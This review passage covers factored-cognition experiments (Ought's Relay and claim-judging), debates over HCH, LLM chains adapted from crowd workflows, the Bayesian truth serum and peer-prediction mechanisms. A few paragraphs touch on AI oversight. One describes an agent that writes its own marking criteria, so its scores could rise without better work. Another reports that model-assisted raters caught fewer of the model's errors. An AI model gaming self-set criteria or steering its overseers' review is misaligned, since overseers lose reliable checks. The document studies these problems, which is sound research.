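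In Relay, which Ought ran at about the same time, programmers worked in sequence rather than in a tree. They took ten-minute turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that require some programming, and each left notes and code for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four.

One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The relays averaged seven turns, or 70 minutes, so many stopped before they had used much more time than a single person would have. The longest chain is more discouraging because it took 41 players nearly seven hours and probably failed because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn.

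Ought drew few conclusions about splitting from this. Some players could not have solved the puzzles even alone, and players needed several turns to learn that leaving the work in good order was more useful than rushing ahead. Restating the problem in simpler terms and writing tests for each part seemed to help. One player remembered making the most progress when there was a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Relay is a loose test of factored cognition because players had limited time but could read everything.

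### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) turned from solving problems to judging arguments, which is closer to what someone supervising AI would do. An Ought employee, acting as an expert, read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to rebut each step using only quotations.

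The judges had not read the review. Each assessed a single step by estimating either how likely a subclaim was given the quotations or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people assessed each step. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the entire exchange.

The main analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. For comparison, Ought showed judges the claim alone, and the claim with quotations but no subclaims. A few more claims had enough judgments for these simpler tests.

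| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, judged in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so 69 per cent is a modest success. That figure also depends on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. In the last row, a step fails if roughly the most doubtful judge's estimate is below 23 per cent. If a step instead needs a median estimate above 75 per cent to pass, overall accuracy drops to 55 per cent. The choice matters so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

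The small gap between the last two rows is a bigger problem for factored cognition than the overall score. Its proponents hope that deeper trees can settle questions that shallow ones cannot, but Ought could not show that subclaims had helped, even though some judges in the last group saw more text.

One false claim that got through was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues are scattered and the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation. Ought suggested letting critics make claims of their own. That would have helped here, but someone would also have had to judge the critic's claim, which would have made the tree bigger.

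Other claims failed even though they were true. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film sound good without ever saying it is good, and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole. In one intermediate setting, judges wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that key evidence was missing. It is hard for a critic to show that evidence is missing using only quotations.

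Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Ought also warned against applying the results widely, because its own staff had written both the claims and the arguments and had chosen claims that suited the format.

### Whether hard problems can be split

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Relay's outcome was predictable from ordinary working life. In a deliberately one-sided piece that he said conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He suspected that only people with little experience of companies could believe that intellectual work splits well. For example, he expected a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a legal expert, even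 though people have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to make such collaboration work.

Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, replied that companies have problems that copies of one person would not. Economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that the people in them want different things, and most of the inefficiency disappears from the models when that assumption is removed. HCH also has unlimited free labour, so it can use forms of coordination that would be too expensive for a company.

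Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who did seem to share a goal, and coordination was still a problem. Another participant's household had the same problem during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection. They did better once they let everyone do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They needed the price because nobody could easily tell how much an outing mattered to somebody else.

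Even well-meaning participants may produce bad answers. Wentworth imagined someone deep in the tree who ignores the question and sends an urgent message to the person at the top, with an argument attached. If the argument is persuasive, the next person passes it on. In a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top will be the ones that people most want to pass on, whether or not they are true.

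Wentworth did accept one point from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had predicted Relay's difficulties before anyone played it. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so an elaborate procedure requires more training as the company grows, but one model can learn the procedure once and fill every role. Wentworth replied that if HCH depends on this advantage, it ought to be central to the proposals, and researchers should be testing such procedures on people now. He was less impressed by Shah's point that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a bureaucracy of 2<sup>100</sup> agents, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

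The crowd experiments suggest that shared motives settle only part of this dispute. Some Soylent workers cut a phrase while others cut the parenthesis that belonged to it, and politics played no part in the error. Two copies of one conscientious editor could have made the same mistake, because neither could see the other's cut. Free labour would help there, since a third copy could check that the edits fit together. It helps less when nobody knows which check to ask for. An engineer who shared Wentworth's doubts recalled projects in which the best fix for a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, which someone could see only by understanding both the laser and the algorithm.

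Amplification requires less than Wentworth's contract example implies, because the group only has to do slightly better than one copy working alone. But it has to do so in every round, on all the subquestions that matter. In response to examples of problems that split well, such as assembly lines, Wentworth replied that one important piece that people cannot split is enough to make the plan fail.

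### Language models as the crowd

From 2023, researchers used language models directly in crowd workflows and acknowledged where the workflows came from. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, rebuilt crowdsourcing pipelines with models in place of workers. Success varied with the skills each subtask required and with how well the person giving the instructions understood what models can do.

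*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on chains, in which the output of one language model call feeds into the next. The team also rebuilt three crowd systems as chains, including Soylent's text shortening and a story-writing workflow called Mechanical Novel. Human raters preferred the stories from the chain to stories that the model wrote from a single prompt. But the chain needed more explicit help than the original crowd to produce varied ideas, because repeated answers from one model differ less usefully than answers from different people. The team also warns that models are limited in how well they can check their own work, a difficulty of which the unanimous Hughs are an extreme case.

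Crowd workers had meanwhile begun to use language models for their tasks. In 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* examined summaries of medical abstracts that paid Mechanical Turk workers had submitted, and concluded that models were already producing much of this kind of text. Later comparisons between models and crowds therefore need some assurance that people did the crowd's work.

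The choice between a fixed plan and one that the workers make has also carried over to language models. According to *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a list of subtasks written by people suits work with a well-known process, such as software development, and makes results less variable. It adapts poorly to unusual inputs, which is a reason to let the model plan. However, a model that plans its own work also has to check it. In the system that *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes, one model splits a task, solves the pieces and judges whether it has solved them, though a subtask that the model invented "has no ground-truth check". The developers train the model to write marking criteria, but don't use task success as the reward for those criteria. The same model writes the criteria and does the work, so its marks could rise without the work improving.

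Most of this research aims to improve output, and its results don't show that splitting tasks helps a person supervise a model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers splitting AI-generated research into parts that people can check, and finds it unclear whether this or other scalable oversight proposals would work for such loosely defined tasks.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. In one condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into subtasks and answered those it was confident about. The human rater could edit these answers and had to supply the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

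The majority answer of three raters was right 64.5 per cent of the time with this help and 62.5 per cent without it. But the raters corrected fewer of Gemini's mistakes with the help, which matters more for oversight than the small overall gain. On items that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The share of unsafe plans they recognised also fell, from 89.7 to 84.9 per cent.

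Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes, but their records suggest how it could have. On a set of questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Unlike Hugh, who writes his own subquestions, these raters got theirs from the kind of system an overseer is supposed to check.

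## The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers more common than predicted

A scoring rule can reward a surgeon's honest forecast because everyone eventually learns whether the patient still needs glasses. But when a clinic asks former patients whether they regret the operation, only the patients know the answer, and one who feels foolish about the expense can deny any regret without being caught. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would make matters worse, because it would give patients with sincere but unusual opinions a reason to lie.

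In a 2004 paper in *Science*, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. It also rewards people for accurately predicting how often others will give each answer. The organiser doesn't need to know what people believed beforehand, but does need to offer a fixed list of answers.

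### How the scoring works

Suppose 30 per cent of the clinic's patients say they regret the operation. These patients predicted on average that 35 per cent would say so, and the others predicted 16 per cent. The geometric mean of all the forecasts, which comes from averaging their logarithms, is about 20 per cent. The information score for "yes" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to that mean, or ln(0.30/0.20), about 0.41. "No" had a frequency of 70 per cent and a geometric mean forecast of 78 per cent, so it scores ln(0.70/0.78), about −0.11. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same information score.

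The prediction score works like the logarithmic rule for the surgeon, with the survey's own results as the outcome. A perfect forecast scores zero and anything else scores less. Here a forecast of 35 per cent scores about −0.01 and a forecast of 16 per cent about −0.06. The total for someone who gives answer *k* is

ln(*x*<sub>k</sub> / *y*<sub>k</sub>) + α Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> ln(*p*<sub>j</sub> / *x*<sub>j</sub>),

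where *x* is the actual frequency of an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of the forecasts for it, *p* is this person's own forecast, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. The organiser chooses the weight α, which must be above zero. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, set it to 1, which makes everyone's scores add up to zero.

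### Why honesty pays

The name refers to Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. A patient who regrets the operation knows of at least one case of regret, their own, and so should expect regret to be more common than a satisfied patient would. The same reasoning applies to satisfaction. Each patient expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common that patient's opinion is, and so expects that opinion to be the surprisingly common one.

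This example uses numbers from *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014). Suppose a new film is either a hit, which 80 per cent of viewers will like, or a flop, which 10 per cent will like. Before seeing it, everyone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is a hit. A viewer who likes it raises that estimate to 95 per cent and predicts that 76 per cent of the others will like it. A viewer who dislikes it predicts that 34 per cent of the others will like it. If a very large audience answers honestly, the information scores are as follows.

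| Answer | If the film is a hit | If the film is a flop |
|---|---|---|
| "I liked it" | 0.21 | −1.30 |
| "I didn't like it" | −0.37 | 0.41 |

A viewer who liked the film is 95 per cent sure that the first column applies. For this viewer, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.13 and a lie has an expected score of −0.33. For a viewer who disliked it, the expected scores are 0.14 for honesty and −0.79 for lying. Neither gains by lying if everyone else is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

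The general proof treats an answer as an implicit forecast. On average, saying "I liked it" earns what the logarithmic rule would pay for the forecast that someone who liked the film would make about whether it is a hit, minus an amount that doesn't depend on the answer. That rule pays most for reporting one's real belief, so viewers do best by giving their real opinion. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives a simpler proof based on the principle that distorting a message can't make it more informative.

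Under the theorem, the average information score is also higher when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium. For example, if all patients say "no" and predict that everyone will, each gets ln(1/1), which is zero. But this advantage disappears from the total score when α is 1, because respondents' total scores then add up to zero however they behave. An organiser who wants an honest group to earn more than a dishonest one must set α below 1.

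### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and differs only because of their own opinion. Suppose instead that one patient knows a newspaper has misled all the others with exaggerated stories of regret. That patient expects "yes" to be less common than the others predict, and so does best to answer "no", whatever their true answer is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) observes that an organiser who accepted the common prior assumption could ask just one respondent for a forecast.

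The serum also works poorly when shared knowledge is too precise. If the clinic has published the answers of 10,000 earlier patients, one more opinion hardly changes anyone's forecast. Everyone predicts about the same figure, both answers score close to zero, and lying barely lowers a patient's score. Prelec identified this limit, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum as a training reward for language models.

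People's opinions must also be independent given the state of the world. In the film example, if viewers knew that the film was a hit, they would learn nothing more about one viewer's opinion from another's. This condition fails if groups of friends talk one another into liking the film. Prelec also recognised a related difficulty, that people may give the same answer for different reasons. A patient who regrets the operation because of its price has learned little about how many others have dry eyes. People gain less from honesty when their own opinions give them weaker evidence about others.

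In three online experiments, Frank and colleagues found that people expected others to answer much as they had. This supports the basic assumption of Bayesian reasoning, but the proof also requires people to adjust their forecasts by the right amount. Respondents usually have to trust that answering honestly is in their interest, because organisers seldom explain the scoring formula. *Eliciting health beliefs* adds that forecasting other people's answers makes a survey more demanding and less transparent.

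### Making it work for three people

Prelec's theorem is for very large groups. It also holds for some smaller ones, but the minimum size depends on the common prior, which the organiser doesn't know. An organiser who consults only a handful of experts therefore can't be sure that the theorem applies.

Witkowski and Parkes show that the serum can reward lying when only three people have seen the film. A viewer who liked it has an expected total score of −0.45 for saying so and 0.30 for lying. This happens because Prelec adds one imaginary vote for each answer to avoid frequencies of zero. In a group of three, each comparison between a viewer's answer and the others' votes uses one real vote and two imaginary ones. The frequency of "I liked it" therefore cannot exceed two thirds, but viewers who liked the film predict 76 per cent, so the answer looks less common than predicted even when everyone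 likes the film.

The same paper offers a repair for yes-or-no questions that works for any group of three or more. Viewers still give an answer and a forecast, but the mechanism uses one viewer's answer to adjust another's forecast. Suppose Ann and Carl like the film and Ben doesn't, so Ben predicts that 34 per cent of viewers will like it. The mechanism raises Ben's forecast by 34 points, to 68 per cent, if Ann says she liked the film, and lowers it by 34 points, to zero, if she says she didn't. The adjustment is always the distance from the forecast to zero or 100 per cent, whichever is nearer. The mechanism then scores the adjusted forecast against Carl's answer and gives Ann the score. She also gets a score for her own forecast, as before.

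The adjustment works because Ben's forecast takes account of his opinion but not Ann's. Ann liked the film, so if she knew Ben's opinion, she would predict more than 34 per cent. If she had disliked it, she would predict less. Her honest answer therefore always moves the forecast towards what she would believe, and a lie moves it equally far the other way. Witkowski and Parkes use a quadratic scoring rule because, unlike the logarithmic rule, it always gives the higher expected score to the forecast nearer to a person's real belief. Before Ann knows Ben's opinion, her expected information score is 0.79 if she answers honestly and 0.66 if she lies.

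Total scores in this version always lie between 0 and 2, whereas under Prelec's formula, someone who forecasts that nobody will give a particular answer can lose an unlimited amount if anyone does. But this version still requires a common prior and still has equilibria in which people aren't honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that honesty is an equilibrium in another version for finite groups, and some other payment rules don't require forecasts.

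### Does it make people more honest?

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the serum mainly with questions about what people recognised. Participants became more truthful when they saw what their answers had earned. In one test, the incentive worked even though nobody had explained the payments or asked for honesty. This is useful evidence about the formula itself, but the test had only 27 participants.

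Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec applied the serum to a more sensitive subject in a survey published in 2012. They e-mailed 5,964 academic psychologists at American universities to ask whether they had engaged in any of ten questionable research practices. Of these, 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores. Instead, they told one group that a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice would depend on the truthfulness of the answers, as measured by the serum. For the other group, the donation didn't depend on the answers.

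More people in the serum group admitted to eight of the nine practices other than falsifying data. The share who admitted reporting an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it rose from 27 to 35 per cent, and the share who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 16 to 23 per cent. Only these two differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of practices tested. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, which could be chance. The survey couldn't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of simply asking people to be truthful.

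Frank and colleagues tested the serum on a task where they knew what honest answers would look like. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. In the ordinary group of 2,032 people, 43 per cent of reported flips were tails. In the serum group of 1,822, who could win a 50-cent bonus for a high information score, 47 per cent were tails, which closed more than half the gap to the 50 per cent expected from honest reports. In a second experiment, with dice, the serum also brought reports closer to what chance would produce. Paying the ordinary group more did not have this effect.

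The serum's mathematics probably did not produce this improvement. A person's coin flip gives them no information about other people's flips. If everyone reported honestly and predicted half heads, both answers would have an information score of zero, and claiming heads would still earn the extra cent. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may come from "the threat of an honesty measuring algorithm". In the dice experiment, they showed some participants the information score for each possible answer, but this group was not significantly more honest than those who only knew that an algorithm was in use.

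Two later studies were registered reports, for which journals review the plan before the researchers collect data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen used seven questions on topics such as torture and free choice. They found no significant difference between people paid under the serum and people paid a flat fee, although Schoenegger had previously found one with the same questions. They caution that the serum could still have an effect too small for them to detect. They also found weak evidence that forecasting others' answers changes people's own, which would make any effect of the serum harder to interpret.

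Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements. They expected more agreement under the serum but found less. Paying some participants a bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, didn't help. They concluded that their results cast "serious doubt" on the method for getting people to admit to unpopular views. This conclusion assumes that agreement is the more honest response, as does the favorable reading of the psychologists' survey.

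Together, the experiments give little reason to rely on the serum with ordinary survey respondents. Most of them tested what people do when told that an algorithm from MIT rewards honesty. Experiments in which people answer many questions and learn from their scores, as some of Weaver and Prelec's participants did, would show more clearly whether people respond to the incentive itself.

### Honest answers and true ones

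Even if the Bayesian truth serum worked perfectly, it would reward people for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. That is enough when the clinic asks about regret, but not when a patient asks a panel of surgeons whether an operation is safe, because surgeons can sincerely believe something false.

The forecasts can also help with this problem if the organiser uses them to choose an answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule, which selects whichever answer is more common than people predicted. The paper illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered.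 "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule selects it.

Weighting votes by confidence can't always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions, the one about Philadelphia and another about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, two thirds of people answer yes to each question with 67 per cent confidence, and one third answer no with 83 per cent confidence. The right answers differ, but a rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions. People's predictions of the vote distinguish the two. For Philadelphia, yes voters predict 86 per cent yes and no voters predict 71, so the actual 67 per cent is lower than predicted. For Columbia, they predict 50 and 25 per cent, so the same 67 per cent is higher than predicted.

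Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, pictures of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote overall. The gain was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information. On the art questions, the majority was worse at recognizing expensive works than its individual members. An art professional who saw a work worth $100,000 had about a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the panel to favor a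 high price in order to select it.

The rule has done less well at predicting the future. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with majority voting on American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games. Among students, majority voting picked the winner in 53.9 per cent of 216 football games, and the surprisingly popular rule did so in 51.4 per cent. Among the students who did best on a football quiz, the rule was right in 60.2 per cent of games and majority voting in 59.0 per cent. The rule was also about one percentage point ahead on the elections and on basketball, where most participants were knowledgeable fans. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat both methods in all three full samples.

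The rule depends on what respondents know. In the Philadelphia example, some people had learned the right answer and also knew that most others hadn't. If the available evidence misleads everyone, the rule can select a wrong answer because it best fits that evidence. Surgeons who all trained on the same mistaken textbook would answer the patient honestly and accurately predict one another's answers, and neither the serum nor the surprisingly popular rule would reveal the mistake.

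The rule also assumes that people answer honestly. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can deliberately forecast too few votes for it, which makes its actual vote count look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to discourage this, since it penalizes inaccurate forecasts. The patient would then pay the surgeons according to the serum and use the surprisingly popular rule to decide which answer to believe.

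## Peer prediction: paying people by how their reports relate to others'

Under the Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives a forecast as well as an answer. Under a simpler rule, called output agreement, people give only an answer and are paid when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built the ESP game around this rule and described it in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers who cannot talk to each other see the same picture and type words that describe it. They score when both have typed the same word, and that word becomes a label for the picture. By July 2008, 200,000 players had supplied more than 50 million labels, such as "dog", "man" and "pet" for a picture of a man with a dog.

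Players do well to look at the picture, because its contents are the easiest thing for two strangers to agree on. But the rule rewards the label a partner is likely to type, which may not be the most accurate one. Niklas Lehmann's review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. Few partners will know the species, so the player does better to type "lynx". The ESP game bans some words and pairs players at random for each picture, which makes collusion harder. Banning "lynx" might bring out a less obvious label, but only one that both players are likely to think of. In theory, such a rule can collect only common knowledge. That is good enough for image search but a serious fault in product reviews, where a buyer may most need to hear about an unusual bad experience.

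### Treating an answer as a forecast

Suppose a shop wants honest reviews of a new model of kettle, which is equally likely to be well or badly made. If it is well made, 85 per cent of buyers will have a good experience, compared with 45 per cent if it is badly made. The numbers come from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), who proposed the first peer prediction mechanism in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*.

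Maria has a bad experience with her kettle. This lowers the chance that the model is well made from 50 to 21 per cent. Even so, the chance that another buyer, Tom, had a good experience is 54 per cent. If the shop pays Maria when her report matches Tom's, she should say "good".

Miller and colleagues would instead pay her for a forecast of Tom's report, derived from her own. If she says "good", the shop assigns her a forecast of 0.71 that Tom will say "good", which is the probability a buyer with a good experience should expect. If she says "bad", the shop uses 0.54. It then scores the forecast against Tom's actual report using a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a report of "good" scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, if Tom also says "good", and ln 0.29, or −1.24, if he says "bad". A report of "bad" scores −0.62 if Tom says "good" and −0.77 if he says "bad". If Tom is honest, Maria's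 expected scores are as follows.

| Maria's experience | If she reports "good" | If she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.76 | −0.69 |

Maria does best by reporting honestly in both rows, so honesty is an equilibrium. She has no reason to move her report towards the popular answer, because the forecast attached to "bad" already takes into account that Tom was probably satisfied. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the shop to do it properly. The method works whenever different experiences lead to different forecasts about a peer, and Miller and colleagues show that they do, except by coincidence.

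Miller and colleagues applied an older idea to reviews. They credit economists who had shown from 1979 onwards that an organiser can use correlations between people's private information to make them reveal it. Prelec developed the truth serum independently at about the same time as Miller and colleagues did their work.

Unlike Prelec's method, theirs requires the organiser to know the probabilities in advance. They suggest estimating them from past ratings. But a reviewer might know something the shop doesn't, perhaps that the manufacturer has changed factories, and this could give her a reason to lie to bring the shop's forecast closer to her own. They would therefore let reviewers report such beliefs separately, ideally before trying the product. Lehmann thinks organisers are unlikely to have the necessary knowledge in most real applications.

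### When everyone says "good"

Now suppose Tom says "good" without trying his kettle. Maria scores −0.34 if she also says "good" and −0.62 if she says "bad", whatever happened with her own kettle. Always saying "good" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium. It also pays more than honesty, since it earns each reviewer −0.34 every time, while honest reviewers average −0.63. Always saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, but it pays −0.77, which is less than honesty.

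*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) explains that such equilibria are unavoidable in general, because the organiser can compare reports only with one another. It draws on work by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, who studied how to make the equilibria less attractive. If there are two possible answers and each payment depends on a single peer, either unanimous "good" or unanimous "bad" will always pay more than honesty. Jurca and Faltings therefore compared each person with several peers and paid most for agreeing with the majority but not with everyone. In one four-person version, a particular answer pays $1.50 if two of the other three people also give it, but only 15 cents if all three do. Members of a unanimous group earn 15 cents each, while members of an honest group average 50 cents.

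*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) changes the original mechanism so that the honest equilibrium pays strictly more than any other. But the organiser still has to know everyone's starting beliefs.

### Comparing answers across tasks

Crowd workers usually label many similar items, which gives the organiser more reports to compare. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, notes that much of the research on paying such workers for quality builds on peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used these multiple tasks to deal with uninformative equilibria.

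Suppose Maria and Tom each review several models of kettle, with one model in common. Each gains a point if they agree about the shared model. Each loses a point if Maria's report on a model that only she tried matches Tom's report on a model that only he tried. With the probabilities used above, honest reviewers agree about a shared model 62.5 per cent of the time. They also give the same verdict on two unrelated models 54.5 per cent of the time, because good experiences are common. Their average score is the difference, 0.08. If both always say "good", they agree in both comparisons and score zero. Reviewers who answer at random also average zero.

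The subtraction removes Maria's reason to side with the majority as well. After a bad experience, saying "good" raises her chance of matching Tom on the same model from 46 to 54 per cent. But if the shop compares that report with one on an unrelated model, saying "good" raises her chance of a costly match from 35 to 65 per cent. Because she doesn't know how the shop will use each report, she does best to say "bad".

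The shop no longer needs to know the probabilities, only that two honest people agree about the same kettle more often than they would by chance. When there are two possible answers, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting. The only others that pay as much are those in which everyone swaps the two answers, and anyone who noticed the swap could still use the reports.

With three or more answers, the same rule can reward vagueness. Suppose reviewers can call a kettle "excellent", "good" or "poor". Well-made kettles leave 50 per cent of buyers with an excellent impression, 30 per cent with a good one and 20 per cent with a poor one. For badly made kettles, the figures are 10, 20 and 70 per cent. Honest reviewers average 0.105 points. If they all say "excellent" when they mean "good", their average rises to 0.125, because two reviewers now earn a point when one found a kettle excellent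 and the other found it good.

Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solved this problem with correlated agreement. For every pair of answers *i* and *j*, the organiser considers

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*),

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that two honest people give those answers about the same item, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) are how often each answer occurs overall. If Δ is positive, the two answers count as agreeing even if they are not identical. A pair that agrees in this sense earns a point on a shared task and costs a point on unrelated ones. "Excellent" and "good" occur together more often than chance would predict, so they count as agreeing. Honest reviewers now average 0.125, and they gain nothing by merging the two answers.

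They also lose nothing by it. Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that answering without looking pays strictly less. Some vague strategies can still pay as much as honesty. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative values of Δ. In the kettle example, "excellent" and "good" have the same pattern.

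The organiser has to know which values of Δ are positive but not how large they are. Shnayder and colleagues also describe a version that learns this from the reports, given enough tasks, with a slightly weaker guarantee. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) builds on the method to reward participants who jointly train a machine learning model without pooling their data.

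Kong and Schoenebeck offered a general explanation for why such methods work. Their information-theoretic framework pays people according to the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much one person's reports reveal about another's. Two people who always say "good" earn nothing, because their reports reveal nothing about each other. Distorting a report can't make it more informative, so no lie pays more than honesty. The framework also provided a simpler proof for the truth serum.

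Correlated agreement corresponds to one measure of mutual information, which adds up the sizes of the gaps Δ. Merging "excellent" with "good" leaves that total unchanged. Claude Shannon's original measure falls when people merge answers that imply different forecasts, so it penalizes vagueness. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that Kong and Schoenebeck's approach allows people's observations to be related in any way. Stronger guarantees can require more data. Lehmann reports that one later mechanism from the same authors needs about 20 questions per person when there are ten possible answers.

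### Tests with people

Gao and colleagues tested whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. They recruited nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to play a Halloween game. In the game, a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20 per cent of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. In the other, 70 per cent are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it is, and the clown pays according to what the children say. The instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' past claims, but they couldn't communicate.

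In one condition, two players who both claimed M&M's got $1.50 each, while honest play would have averaged 91 cents. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8 per cent to about 46 per cent by the end, and only about 5 per cent of groups settled on honest reporting. When Gao and colleagues paid players the same for agreeing on either candy, 36 per cent of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

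They then tested two of Jurca and Faltings's fixes on groups of four. The first payment rule eliminated both unanimous equilibria, and the second kept them but paid 15 cents for them, compared with 50 for honesty. Fewer than 2 per cent of groups became unanimous under the second rule, but no group settled on honesty under either. Under the first rule, more than half the players played almost at random. Removing the profitable lie did not lead players to the honest equilibrium, perhaps because they couldn't tell from the payment table that it existed.

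When players received a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds were honest throughout. These players were alone and didn't see anyone else's claims, so the payment rule was not the only difference. They also had nothing to gain by lying, and only had to report a sweet they had already seen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that peer prediction can lead people to lie when they would have been honest for flat pay, but it doesn't show what happens when finding the truth takes effort.

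An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, did require effort. Participants guessed which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles was the right one. They could draw a marble from the right box as a clue if they first completed an extra unpaid task. People whose pay depended on others' guesses did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, though fewer than people whose pay depended on the right answer. The extra clues made their guesses more accurate. The researchers had explained the payments in full without suggesting that honesty was the best strategy, so this is better evidence about the incentive itself than most truth serum experiments. But a very similar mechanism had no effect on truthfulness in another study.

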